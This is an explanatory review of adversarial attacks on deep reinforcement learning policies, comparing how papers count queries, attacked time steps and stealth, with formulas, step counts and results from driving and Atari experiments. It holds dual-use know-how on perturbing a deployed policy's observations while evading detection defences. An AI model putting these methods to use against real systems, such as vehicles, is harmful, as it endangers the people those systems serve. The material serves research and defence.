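# Query cost and stealth in attacks on deep reinforcement learning, and how to compare attacks fairly

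## How an attack on a trained policy works and what it uses up

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. In deep reinforcement learning (DRL), the program's decision rule is a neural network. Researchers have used DRL for board games, video games, robot control and driving. A small, deliberately chosen change to a neural network's input, often too small for a person to notice, can produce a very different output. DRL systems share this well-known weakness, so an attacker who can make such changes to what a system observes can make it lose a game or crash a car.

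In a laboratory, the attacker can study the system for as long as the experiment lasts, and nobody is trying to stop it. Outside the laboratory, access is limited and an operator may notice the attack, so it has to use few resources and be hard to detect. Researchers broadly agree on this, but they measure resource use in different units and test stealth in different ways, so two papers can each claim the more efficient attack without contradicting each other.

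### A driving policy and its return

In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019) attacked a driving agent in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Several times a second, such an agent receives an image of the road and chooses a command, such as steering left. The simulator then moves the car and returns a reward, for example a point for each metre of progress and a large penalty for a collision.

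The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of states s (where the car and everything around it are, and how fast they move), actions a, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π assigns a probability to each action, given what the agent observes. One run from the start to a crash or the finish is an episode, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards:

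G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σₜ γᵗrₜ

Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. V(s) is the policy's expected return from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards.

An image of the road does not show the whole state, since a lorry may hide a cyclist. Surveys of the field therefore use a partially observable version of the model, which separates the state from the observation, but many attack papers use the symbol s for both.

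Once training ends, the network stays fixed. Attack papers call this fixed policy the victim. In an observation attack, the camera delivers s, the attacker adds a perturbation δ, and the victim receives s + δ. The attacker wants the return to be as low as possible:

minimise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], where aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ + δₜ) and ‖δₜ‖∞ ≤ ε at every step t

The last condition means that no pixel may change by more than ε, the perturbation bound. The attacker changes only the image of the road, but the reward depends on the true state sₜ, so the perturbation does harm only if it changes the action.

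Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, set the bound ε at 0.01 for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, or about two and a half of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image. At this bound, their agent for the video game Pong lost every game 21 to 0 under three of the five attacks they tried, though it won every game by the same score without an attack. Bounds vary widely between papers and even within them. Xiao and colleagues used 0.005 and 0.01 on Atari games but ten times as much, 0.05 and 0.1, on the driving simulator TORCS.

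### What changes from attacking an image classifier

Most of these techniques come from work on image classifiers, where the attacker has one image, wants one wrong label, and knows immediately whether the attempt worked. For example, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the classifier's error, then changes every pixel by ε in that direction. The same calculation applied to a policy produces a wrong action, but that action may not affect the outcome.

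Suppose the car travels at 20 metres a second and the policy decides ten times a second. A steering error of two degrees that lasts for one decision puts the car about seven centimetres off its line. The next image shows the error and the policy steers back. The definitions of V and Q turn this into an exact statement about the return that an attack destroys:

V(s₀) − E[G under attack] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

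This holds because Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected value of rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁), so every V except the first cancels in the sum. Each bracket is the expected return lost by taking one action. On an empty straight road, this loss is close to zero for any action, but beside a lorry it may be most of the remaining return. The sum covers the states that the car reaches under attack, so an early error that loses little return can still bring the car to a state where the next error loses a great deal. Xiao and colleagues work with the single-step case and argue for perturbing the frames where the Q-values of different actions differ most, which is the idea behind attacks on selected steps. Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, report collision rates above 90% within three attacks in most of their tests on driving policies.

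The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attack's effect may take several steps to show, which makes it harder to judge whether the attack worked. Delayed effects also complicate the design of attacks. Another survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), separates attacks that push the victim's action away from its normal choice at each step from attacks that minimise the return over the whole episode. An attacker using the second kind can plan ahead, but must usually first train an attack policy against the victim, which takes far more resources. Once trained, that policy needs only a single pass through its own network per step. Much of the disagreement about efficiency is over whether to count the resources used in training.

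An attacker can try a thousand versions of the same picture against a classifier and keep the best, but a car on the road has moved on after the first attempt. Tekgul and Marchal therefore assume that the attacker cannot reset the environment or return to an earlier state, and they object to iterative attacks that need to do so. They also point out that Atari agents commonly choose an action from the last four frames together, three of which are already in memory when the fourth arrives. FGSM perturbs all four, so an attacker who used it on a running agent would have to overwrite the agent's memory, and an attacker with that much access would have little need for adversarial perturbations.

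Then there is the clock. Tekgul and Marchal give the time available for a perturbation as

T_max = 1/(frame rate) − (response time of the victim)

For Pong at 60 frames a second, this comes to about 16 milliseconds. FGSM took 1.3 milliseconds. A perturbation computed in advance and added to every frame took 0.027 milliseconds, after 36 seconds of preparation. A third attack, proposed by Xiao and colleagues, averages gradients over the first frames of an episode and applies the result to all later ones; it took 5.3 seconds. Xiao and colleagues list this attack as real-time. Tekgul and Marchal list it as too slow, because the attacker must either freeze the game during the calculation or let about a hundred decisions go by. Both descriptions are defensible, since the calculation happens once per episode and Xiao and colleagues were evidently referring to the fast steps that follow it.

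### Points of entry and levels of access

An attacker can interfere with more than the camera image. Xiao and colleagues sort attacks by the part of the decision process that the attacker changes: the observations, the actions or the environment's dynamics. For the driving agent, these would mean altering the image before it reaches the network, the steering command before it reaches the wheels, or the grip of the road surface. Wu and colleagues divide the field into attacks on the state, the action, the reward and the model itself, and they count changes to the environment as attacks on the state. Schott and colleagues use only two categories, observations and dynamics. They count a falsified action as a change of dynamics, which is reasonable enough, because a car that turns two degrees more than its driver asked seems to the driver to handle differently.

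The entry point affects how long an intervention lasts. An altered image affects one decision, whereas an altered road surface or a shifted load keeps acting. The entry point also affects whether an attacker could carry out the attack in practice. Of the twelve attacks that Xiao and colleagues tabulate, ten act on observations, and the single attack on dynamics is the only one they mark as physically feasible. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls intercepting inputs before the victim acts "impractical in many real-world applications". One response is to alter the scene instead of the signal. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025), the attacker may make only static changes that could have arisen in the original environment, as if someone had parked a car half a metre further out. Every pixel in the resulting image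 is genuine, so a bound on δ hardly applies. Most work on query cost and stealth nevertheless concerns observation attacks, and so does most of what follows.

An attack is white-box if the attacker has the victim's parameters and can compute gradients, and black-box if the attacker has neither parameters nor gradients. Xiao and colleagues divide attacks further by whether the attacker knows the network's architecture, knows its parameters, and can query it. A victim query is one input to the victim for which the attacker sees the output. That output may be only the chosen action, a probability for each action, or a full list of Q-values. A list of Q-values gives the attacker far more information than the action alone, so two attackers who make the same number of queries can learn quite different amounts about the victim.

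A "no" in the query column can also mislead. In one of the black-box attacks that Xiao and colleagues list, the attacker never queries the victim. Instead, the attacker trains a surrogate, a model that stands in for the victim, and computes perturbations against it, hoping that they will also work on the victim. This requires access to the environment in which the victim was trained, so the attacker uses environment steps (transitions of the real or simulated environment that the attacker observes) where others use queries.

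How realistic these attacks are depends on what an outsider can see. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the attacker can record the victim's states, actions and rewards, on the grounds that such access is common in practice. That seems optimistic about the rewards. As Schott and colleagues note, the reward function is used only for training, so a deployed car doesn't need to emit a reward that an attacker could intercept. The attacker would have to estimate the rewards by watching the car.

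Attacks on training are a separate family with a different kind of budget. In reward poisoning, the attacker falsifies the reward signal while the policy is still learning. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) limits both the total change to the rewards over the whole of training and the largest change at any one step, and keeps both low for stealth. In its main attack on agents with discrete actions, the attacker changes the reward only when the learner departs from the behaviour the attacker wants, so the total change depends on how quickly the learner adopts that behaviour. These amounts of reward can't be converted into queries to a finished policy or into changed pixels, so a ranking that mixed attacks on training with attacks on trained policies would mean very little.

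### Why a deployed system imposes both constraints

The main reason to assume a limit on access is how deployed systems run. A company that offers a policy through an online interface can charge for calls, cap their rate and log them. If the policy runs inside a car, an outsider gets one answer per decision, in real time, and has to put something in front of the camera to get it. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about research settings, where running a policy in its environment is slow because the steps have to happen in order.

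The most direct way to estimate a gradient without seeing inside the network is to nudge each pixel up and then down and compare the outputs, which takes 2n queries for n pixels. At 84 × 84 pixels, a common size for Atari agents, one gradient on one frame takes 14,112 queries. A driving policy that runs ten times a second would need more than 23 minutes to process them, and the frame would be useless long before then. Schott and colleagues report that query-based attacks designed to use fewer queries still need hundreds to thousands per perturbation, and even a hundred would take this policy ten seconds.

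The value of an attack depends on whether the operator's system recognises it in time to respond. Tekgul and Marchal tested an existing defence called Visual Foresight, which predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions. If the action values that follow from the prediction do not fit the action the victim is about to take, the system treats the actual frame as tampered with and uses the action that suits the predicted frame. In Pong with ε at 0.01, FGSM lowered the undefended agent's score from +21 to −21. With the defence in place, the agent scored +21 under the same attack, although the perturbation was just as small. The defence is far from complete, since the defended agent still lost by 21 points under the attack that reuses precomputed gradients averaged over early frames. A car also has cruder fallbacks, such as slowing down or handing control to a simpler program. Some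 fallbacks work without detecting attacks. For example, a safety shield, as Schott and colleagues describe it, replaces any action that breaks a safety rule, whatever the reason for the action.

The two constraints are often linked, because an attacker who makes fewer queries is also harder to catch. In a moving car, each query is also an attacked step. The attacker shows the victim a changed image, the victim acts on it, and anyone monitoring the images or the driving may notice. An attacker who queries an online interface doesn't need a moving car, but the queries leave a log, and the 14,112 near-copies of one frame that a pixel-by-pixel search produces look nothing like ordinary driving.

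Stealth can require more computation or more queries. FGSM uses one gradient calculation and changes every pixel by the full amount the bound allows. Methods that search for the smallest perturbation that still changes the decision are less conspicuous, but Schott and colleagues estimate that the best-known of them, the Carlini and Wagner attack, takes thousands to tens of thousands of gradient calculations. Huang and colleagues therefore treat strength, imperceptibility and a low number of queries as competing aims.

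However, an attacker with a private copy of the victim, or a good enough simulator and surrogate, can do all the probing where no operator can see it, so even extensive preparation may raise no alarm. The total number of queries therefore doesn't show the attacker's risk of detection, which also depends on where the queries are made.

### What an attack consumes

It helps to separate the resources an attacker uses to prepare, before the attack begins, from those it uses at each step while the attack runs. Huang and colleagues separate queries this way, reporting environment queries during the attacker's training, victim queries during that training, and victim queries per step during the attack. Their own method makes no victim queries during the attack. Altogether, an attacker can draw on six resources.

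| Resource | What to count | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked steps | Time steps at which the attacker changes the observation | During the attack | Three or fewer for most collisions in the tests by Fan and colleagues |
| Victim queries | Inputs to the victim whose output the attacker sees | Before and during | 14,112 for one pixel-by-pixel gradient at 84 × 84 |
| Environment steps | Real or simulated transitions that the attacker observes | Mostly before | Training a surrogate in the victim's original environment |
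| Offline data | Recorded observations, actions and rewards | Before | One recorded episode for the precomputed perturbations of Tekgul and Marchal |
| Computation per step | Time per perturbation, against the deadline | During the attack | 0.027 milliseconds out of 16 in Pong |
| Exposure to detection | The chance that the operator's test raises an alarm | Before and during | FGSM in Pong, which Visual Foresight cancelled |

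One event can fall under several headings. An attacker who perturbs a running victim and records what happens uses an attacked step, a victim query and an environment step, so adding up the rows would count that event three times.

Exposure is the hardest of the six to quantify because it depends on the defender's test as much as on the attack. Many papers instead report imperceptibility, which is how little a single observation appears to have changed. This differs from detectability, which is how well a test can distinguish attacked sequences of observations from normal ones at a stated false-alarm rate. A statistical test may easily detect an attack from a sequence of frames even if no human could find the perturbation in any one of them.

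## The view that an efficient attack touches few time steps

Because the risk of detection is hard to measure, many researchers count attacked time steps instead. They call an attack efficient if it ruins an episode by altering only a few observations, and they also take that small number as evidence of stealth.

### The case for counting attacked steps

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) point out in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a wrong move in Pong doesn't matter while the ball is far from the paddle but can lose the point when the ball is about to arrive. An attacker who perturbs every frame therefore leaves hundreds of altered images for the operator to find, most of which did no harm.

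Altering fewer time steps could make an attack much harder to detect. Suppose the operator's system checks each observation separately and recognises an altered one with probability q. If the checks are independent, an attack that alters k observations goes undetected with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. With q at 5%, an attack on one step goes undetected 95% of the time, and an attack on 80 steps less than 2% of the time. This assumes that every altered frame is equally hard to recognise and that the system doesn't compare successive frames.

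Attackers also have practical reasons to alter few time steps. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can easily detect and correct manipulated inputs if there are too many of them. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) mention in *Minimalistic Attacks* attackers whose communication budget is too small to alter every frame.

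### A budget of N steps

Sun and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

minimise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], where aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ + kₜδₜ), kₜ ∈ {0, 1} and Σₜ kₜ ≤ N

Here the attacker perturbs the observation at step t if kₜ = 1 and leaves it unchanged if kₜ = 0. The attacker may perturb at most N steps, where N is far smaller than the length of the episode. Lin and colleagues had stated almost the same problem in 2017 in different notation. Neither version includes the perturbation bound ε, so an attacker limited to one step could in theory replace the whole image. In practice, both groups chose perturbation methods that keep the change small.

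The formula for lost return in the previous section helps to explain why a small N can be enough. At a step that the attacker leaves alone, the victim follows its own policy, and V(s) is by definition the average of Q(s, a) over that policy's choices. The expected loss at such a step is zero, which leaves only the attacked steps in the sum:

V(s₀) − E[G under attack] = E[ Σₜ kₜγᵗ ( V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

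If a few of these brackets are large and the rest are close to zero, as in Pong, an attacker who picks the right steps loses little by ignoring the others. The right steps are hard to find because there are about 83 billion ways to choose five steps from an episode of 400, even before deciding what to do at each one, and each attacked step changes the states that follow. Researchers therefore split the problem into when to attack and how to perturb. They mostly use existing methods to perturb. To decide when to attack, they need a proxy for the loss V(s) − Q(s, a), and this line of work has largely been a search for better proxies.

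### From every frame to a threshold

The earliest attacks had no timing rule. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) showed that small perturbations could defeat policies trained with three algorithms on four Atari games. The attacker perturbed every frame, a tactic that Lin and colleagues call the uniform attack.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, tested three schedules that compute fewer perturbations than one per frame, using FGSM with ε at 0.001 on a Pong agent. When they perturbed only every tenth frame, the attack was not particularly effective. When they computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it in the frames between, the attack worked as well as when they computed one for every frame. In the third schedule, they perturbed a frame only if the victim's value estimate V(s) exceeded 1.4, reasoning that a high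 value meant a reward was near. This altered 120 frames per episode on average, against 125 when perturbing every tenth frame, and did far more damage.

That last comparison is good evidence for the view, since the game, the perturbation method and the number of attacked steps were all nearly the same and only the timing differed. The second schedule fits the view less well. It alters every frame, so its step count is the same as the uniform attack's, but it needs only a tenth of the gradient calculations. It would suit an attacker short of computing time, but not one worried about checks on individual frames.

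A high V(s) means that the victim has a lot to lose, but it doesn't follow that the next action can lose it. Lin and colleagues therefore looked at how strongly the victim prefers one action over another:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

The attacker perturbs the observation whenever c(s) reaches a threshold β. If the victim outputs Q-values, the attacker first converts them to probabilities with the softmax function, which gives higher Q-values higher probabilities. At these steps, the attacker uses the Carlini and Wagner attack to push the victim towards its least probable action. Across five Atari games and two training algorithms, attacking an average of 25% of the steps did as much damage as attacking all of them.

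Later attacks exploited a weakness in this threshold rule, which is that a victim's confidence is only loosely related to how much return a mistake loses. If a victim has two actions with Q-values of 10 and 0, the softmax makes c(s) almost exactly 1. Q-values of 20 and 0 give practically the same c(s), although the mistake loses twice as much return. The attacker also controls the number of attacked steps only indirectly, through β.

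### Predicting the damage, or learning it

Sun and colleagues proposed two replacements. In the critical point attack, the attacker trains a model that predicts the next state from the present state and action. During the episode, the attacker uses the model to predict the state M steps ahead, once with the victim behaving normally and once for each sequence of N wrong actions that an attack could force. The attacker strikes when |T(s′) − T(s)| exceeds a threshold, where T rates how dangerous a state is, s is the predicted state without an attack, and s′ is the predicted state with one.

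For the driving simulator TORCS, T is the car's distance from the centre of the road. At each step the attacker tries 200 steering angles and looks three steps ahead. In Sun and colleagues' example, no steering angle was dangerous enough at step 36, but at step 64 one of them would have put the car far off course by step 67. The predictions identified the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy. However, someone has to design T for each task. Sun and colleagues tried using the victim's reward instead, but the reward predictions became inaccurate over longer horizons.

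Their other method, the antagonist attack, needs no such function. It uses reinforcement learning to train a second agent whose reward is the negative of the victim's. At every step, this agent outputs a number between 0 and 1 and a target action. If the number is above 0.5 and the attacker has not used up its budget of N steps, the attacker forces the victim to take that action.

The table shows how many steps each method had to attack to succeed in Sun and colleagues' experiments. The last four tasks involve robots and a balancing pole in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

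| Task | Threshold rule of Lin and colleagues | Critical point attack | Antagonist attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORCS | about 80 | 1 | – |
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| InvertedPendulum | – | – | 2 |
| Hopper | – | – | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | – | – | 5 |
| Walker2d | – | – | 3 |

The threshold rule needs discrete actions to compare, so for TORCS Sun and colleagues trained an additional victim with seven steering positions. The rule tended to select steps on a straight, where the victim was earning the most reward and strongly preferred its action, but predicted damage was highest near a corner, where the car was unstable. The rule therefore used most of its 80 steps when the victim was confident and safe. Fan and colleagues' finding that three attacks usually suffice for a collision also suggests that a few well-timed steps can be enough.

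The gap in the two Atari games is smaller than Sun and colleagues suggest in their introduction. They compare their one or two steps with the 25% of steps that Lin and colleagues supposedly needed for "the same applications", but that 25% is an average over five games, which included Pong but neither Breakout nor TORCS. When Sun and colleagues ran the threshold rule themselves, it needed 9.0% of the steps in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout. Going from six steps to two, or from five to two, is a real improvement, but a much smaller one than going from a quarter of an episode to two steps.

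The step counts seem to cover a single point or life rather than a whole game. If six steps are 9.0% of the total, the total is about 67 steps, and the same calculation for Breakout gives about 111. A full game of Pong is far longer. Kos and Song's episodes must have lasted around 1,250 frames, since every tenth frame came to 125. Sun and colleagues also say "in one life cycle" when they report the antagonist's three steps. They mention Kos and Song's 120 frames as a sign of inefficiency, but that number covers a whole game. If the victim lost all 21 points, Kos and Song attacked about six frames per point, the same as the threshold rule.

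### What the step count leaves out

A count of attacked steps leaves out the data needed to prepare the attack. The prediction model needed about 20 million frames for training and another 5 million for testing. Sun and colleagues took the training data from the victim's own training process, which an outsider could seldom record. They trained the MuJoCo antagonists for 8 million frames, with separate versions for budgets of one to five steps.

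The attacker also evaluates the victim at the steps it leaves untouched. Going by the published algorithm, the TORCS attack evaluates the victim three times for the normal forecast and twice for each of the 200 steering angles, so about 400 times at a step where it finds nothing worth attacking. Without a private copy of the victim, the attacker would have to send about 400 queries for every decision the car makes.

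Sun and colleagues do assume a copy of the victim, since they compute their perturbations with the Carlini and Wagner attack, which needs the victim's gradients. They rely on this method to force any chosen action with 100% success. An attack with a budget of one step depends on that reliability, because an attacker whose perturbation fails at the corner gets no second chance. Their claim that the antagonist can defeat a MuJoCo agent within 20 milliseconds is also doubtful. They multiply five steps by the 4 milliseconds that each step takes, which assumes that the attacked steps are consecutive and that computing the perturbations takes no extra time.

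Lin and colleagues, Sun and colleagues and Qu and colleagues all give detection as a reason for attacking fewer steps, but none of them ran a detector. They measured return and the number of attacked steps, so their results supply k but not q for the calculation at the start of this section. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* reports the share of 1,000 altered states per attack that two detectors caught. That share is an estimate of q, but it doesn't depend on how many states an attacker alters in an episode.

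### Fewer pixels and no gradients

Qu and colleagues removed the white-box assumption and tightened the budget further. Their attacker sees only the victim's action probabilities, alters a few pixels, and does so in a few selected frames. To choose the frames, they use the normalised entropy of the m action probabilities:

ζ(s) = − Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ / log m

ζ(s) is 1 when the victim gives every action the same probability and close to 0 when it gives one action nearly all the probability. The attacker strikes when ζ(s) falls below a threshold, so the rule is similar to Lin and colleagues' and raises the same doubt about whether confidence indicates danger. A genetic algorithm chooses the pixels by generating candidate changes, keeping the best and recombining them. It maximises the highest probability of any other action minus the probability of the action the victim originally preferred. The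 search stops once this difference is positive, because the victim's decision has then changed.

In Breakout, changing one pixel in an average of six frames out of 535 cut one agent's score from 224 to 13.7. The score of an agent trained with another algorithm also fell sharply when the attacker altered 27 frames. The attack requires no training of a surrogate or an attack policy, but it uses many queries. The genetic algorithm may evaluate the victim up to 400 times for each attacked frame, so six frames could take 2,400 queries, and the entropy rule also needs the victim's output on all the remaining frames. Qu and colleagues found that starting the search from the previous frame's solution made it much faster and sometimes unnecessary, which would help an attacker who targets neighbouring frames.

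The single pixel may take any value from 0 to 255, so its change can exceed the small ε that bounds an attack making tiny changes across the whole image. The other 7,055 pixels stay unchanged. Which of the two attacks an operator would notice first depends on how the operator checks the images.

The percentages also need care here, because a successful attack reduces the total number of steps used to calculate them. Qu and colleagues observed that episodes became shorter as they attacked more frames, since the agent loses a life when it misses the ball. If two attackers each alter six frames, the one who ends the game sooner will report the higher percentage.

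### Combining damage and step count in one score

Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a single number for effectiveness and stealth. With the equal weights that they used, it is

score = ½ (success rate − attack rate) + ½ (share of return destroyed)

The success rate is the fraction of attacked steps at which the victim's action changed, and the attack rate is the fraction of all steps that the attacker perturbed. The last term is 0 if the victim keeps its best possible return and 1 if its return falls to the worst possible. Li and colleagues compare three attacks on Pong that left the victim with similar returns, between −8.7 and −11.4 points. The attack rates were 56%, 15% and 4%, and the scores were 0.58, 0.78 and 0.86, a difference that return alone would not have shown.

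However, the score can be nearly the same for attacks that do very different amounts of damage. If an attack perturbs every step, always changes the action and reduces the return to the worst possible value, the success rate and the attack rate cancel, leaving a score of 0.5. An attack that perturbs 1% of the steps, always changes the action and does no harm scores 0.495. The scores are this close because the formula gives one percentage point of attacked steps the same weight as one percentage point of return, and Li and colleagues give no reason based on detection for that weighting. The success rate can also overstate an attack's effect. Kos and Song point out that the six actions in Pong have only three distinct effects, so a changed action may move the paddle just as before.

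Li and colleagues trained an attacker to maximise their score by deciding at each step whether to perturb the observation. It had white-box access and up to 10 million training steps, neither of which lowers the score. The training also transferred poorly between games. An attacker trained on Pong scored 0.98 there, but one trained on Seaquest scored 0.04 on Pong.

### Whether an attacker can find the critical steps

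All these methods assume that critical steps exist and that the attacker can recognise them in time. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack* disputes the second assumption. Its attacker perturbs every step, using a trained network that takes earlier perturbations into account. The paper attributes the weaker results of step-selecting attacks to the difficulty of locating critical states. Its figures for Breakout are average scores under attack, given as a range over four victims that scored between 356 and 427 without an attack. "Skip" is the paper's name for the method of Kos and Song, and EDGE is another method that looks for the key parts of an episode.

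| Attack | White-box | Black-box, through a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM on every frame | 34–41 | 118–130 |
| Skip | 31–39 | 88–95 |
| Threshold rule of Lin and colleagues | 44–58 | 68–70 |
| EDGE | 43–50 | 57–61 |

In the white-box test, the threshold rule and EDGE did less damage than FGSM, but Skip did more to three of the four victims, contrary to the paper's summary. In the black-box test, all three step-selecting attacks did far more damage than FGSM. The perturbation method is probably part of the reason, since EDGE uses the Carlini and Wagner attack, so the results can't be attributed to timing alone. The table also doesn't show how many steps each attack altered, so a reader can't tell how many the extra damage required.

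Li and colleagues provide better support for the objection. Their score rewards a low attack rate, but the threshold rule still scored below the uniform attack in Ms. Pac-Man and Fishing Derby with all three perturbation methods they tried. In those games, skipping steps evidently weakened the attack enough to outweigh the benefit of a lower attack rate.

Choosing the right time steps helps little if the perturbation no longer changes the action. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack* also tested Pong agents that had trained on attacked observations. One of them scored 17.9 without an attack, 16.1 under FGSM and 15.1 under the threshold rule, but −10.2 when the paper's own attack was applied at every step.

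Selecting steps also takes time. In Pong, the threshold rule took 13.4 milliseconds per altered frame and FGSM took 5.3, because an attacker using the threshold rule must also assess the frames it leaves alone. Measuring time per altered frame is a little unfair to the threshold rule, however. If it altered a quarter of the frames, its total would be about 3.4 milliseconds per frame of the game, less than FGSM's.

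Work on driving suggests that a tight budget makes learning harder. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) also describes opportunities for attack as sparse, occurring, for example, when a car crosses an intersection. It reports that earlier attackers trained to act infrequently achieved collision rates comparable to those of frequent attackers. But limiting how often an attacker can act restricts its exploration during training, because it has few chances to learn what its actions do. The paper addresses this by guiding the attacker with expert knowledge from earlier tasks, which adds another kind of preparation.

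*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) questions whether the single step is the right unit of attack. In its setting, several agents cooperate, and the attacker follows each initial attack with more attacks over a fixed number of further steps, w. A Transformer, a network designed for sequences, predicts how much the whole burst would reduce the Q-value, and the attacker favours the starting times with the largest predicted reduction. The budget limits the number of initial attacks. With K initial attacks, the attacker perturbs K(w + 1) steps, so a paper that reported only K would understate the number of perturbed steps by a factor of w + 1.

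Some recent agents learn a world model, an internal simulation of their environment, and carry a summary of past observations from one frame to the next. *CIVA* (2026) argues that this summary dilutes the effect of an isolated perturbation, so the effects of attacks planned one frame at a time do not easily accumulate. Its attacker perturbs every frame from a chosen moment onwards. It also defines stealth differently, as changes that are smooth over time, spatially structured and close to the clean image. By that standard, one altered frame between two clean ones may be more conspicuous than a slight change that persists.

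Memory could also help an attacker who strikes rarely. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on world-model agents, includes perturbations on every n-th frame to find the lowest frequency that destabilises an agent. Kos and Song tried the same blind schedule in 2017. If a few perturbed frames cause a large loss of return, *ARB4WM* would attribute this to the agent's memory amplifying the perturbations, the opposite of the dilution that *CIVA* describes.

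## The view that efficiency means few interactions with the victim and its environment

Sun and colleagues needed to attack only one step to push a driving agent far off course, but their algorithm evaluates the victim about 400 times at each step where it finds nothing worth attacking. Researchers who study black-box attacks count those evaluations, and they consider an attack efficient if it does the damage with few victim queries and few environment steps. Queries and steps both take time, and an operator can cap the number of queries.

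It also matters when the attacker makes the queries. If an attacker makes P victim queries in preparation and b more at each attacked step, an attack on T steps uses

total victim queries = P + bT

Most progress in this line of work has come from increasing P to reduce b. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on T, which papers on query efficiency seldom discuss.

### How one gradient becomes thousands of queries

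An attacker who has the victim's parameters gets the gradient for a whole image from one backward pass through the network. An attacker without them can fall back on finite differences, nudging each input up and down at a cost of two queries per input. For a loss L calculated from the victim's output, the estimate for input i is

∂L/∂sᵢ ≈ ( L(s + heᵢ) − L(s − heᵢ) ) / 2h

Here h is the size of the nudge, and eᵢ is a vector with a 1 at input i and 0 everywhere else. A colour image of 84 × 84 pixels has three values per pixel, so n is 21,168 and estimating one gradient takes 42,336 queries. A greyscale image of the same size takes 14,112 queries.

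Even this count depends on what the attacker treats as one input. Xiao and colleagues report that a full gradient takes 14,112 queries in their driving experiments, two per pixel position. The first layer of their TORCS network takes twelve channels, enough for four colour frames. An attacker who probed every channel separately would need 169,344 queries.

Finite differences also need an output that changes gradually. Q-values and action probabilities change slightly when the input does. But if a game-playing victim returns only its chosen action, a slight change to one pixel will almost never change that action, so the estimated gradient will be zero nearly everywhere. A robot's motor command is continuous, so an attacker can estimate the gradient from the command alone.

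Xiao and colleagues reduce the number of queries by guessing where the large gradients are. Image networks tend to respond to patches, so pixels that strongly influence the output are often next to each other. The attacker estimates the gradient at k random pixels and keeps the pixels where its magnitude is at least a threshold θ. The attacker then estimates the gradient at the neighbours of those pixels, again keeps the pixels with large gradients, and repeats this step for a fixed number of rounds.

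The method beats random sampling if neighbours of influential pixels are more likely to be influential than pixels in general. Xiao and colleagues state the condition as

p₁ < 1 − P_random(θ)

where p₁ is the probability that the neighbour of a moderately influential pixel falls below the threshold, and P_random(θ) is the share of all pixels that reach it. Suppose that 10% of the pixels in an image are influential. Random sampling then wastes 90% of its queries, and searching among neighbours is better as long as fewer than 90% of those neighbours fall below the threshold. This is a weak requirement, which makes the method plausible for most images.

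They also bound the total error of the estimated gradient, summed over all d inputs:

error ≤ S_θ · C · h² + (d − S_θ) · θ

S_θ is the number of influential inputs, and C depends on the curvature of the loss. The first term comes from the finite size of the nudge, and the second from treating every other input as having no influence. However, the bound assumes the attacker has found all the influential inputs, which the search can't guarantee. If an important patch lies away from every pixel in the initial sample, the attacker may never reach it.

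In the experiments, with the perturbation bound ε at 0.05, the search took an average of 1,233 queries per image for ten rounds, 2,042 for 20, 3,513 for 40 and 5,926 for 100. The numbers for ε at 0.1 were almost the same. These are 58% to 91% fewer than the full 14,112 queries, and Xiao and colleagues report that the attack did about as much damage in TORCS as one using all of them. But a car that makes ten decisions a second would still need about two minutes to process 1,233 queries about a single frame, and Xiao and colleagues accordingly mark the attack as too slow to run in real time.

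### Reusing one perturbation across frames

Xiao and colleagues' averaged-gradient attack can reuse one perturbation for the rest of an episode because successive frames of a drive look much alike. In the black-box version, the attacker estimates the gradients on the first frames by finite differences or by the neighbour search. The attacker can save more queries by using only the 20% of those first frames in which the victim's Q-values vary most between actions. In TORCS, this worked better than using the 20% with the smallest variation.

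With 60 initial frames, the attacker estimates gradients on 12. That takes about 169,000 queries with full finite differences, about 71,000 with 100 rounds of the neighbour search and about 15,000 with ten rounds. The attacker also needs the victim's Q-values on all 60 frames to choose the 12. Estimating a new gradient with ten rounds on every frame of a 1,000-frame episode would take over 1.2 million queries. Xiao and colleagues found that more rounds made the attack stronger, so these totals don't all correspond to the same damage.

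How many initial frames the attacker needs depends on the game. Ten were enough for a strong attack in Pong. In TORCS, ten may have been too few for an accurate estimate, and 60 gave reasonably good results. In Enduro, a simpler driving game, 160 worked better than 10 or 60.

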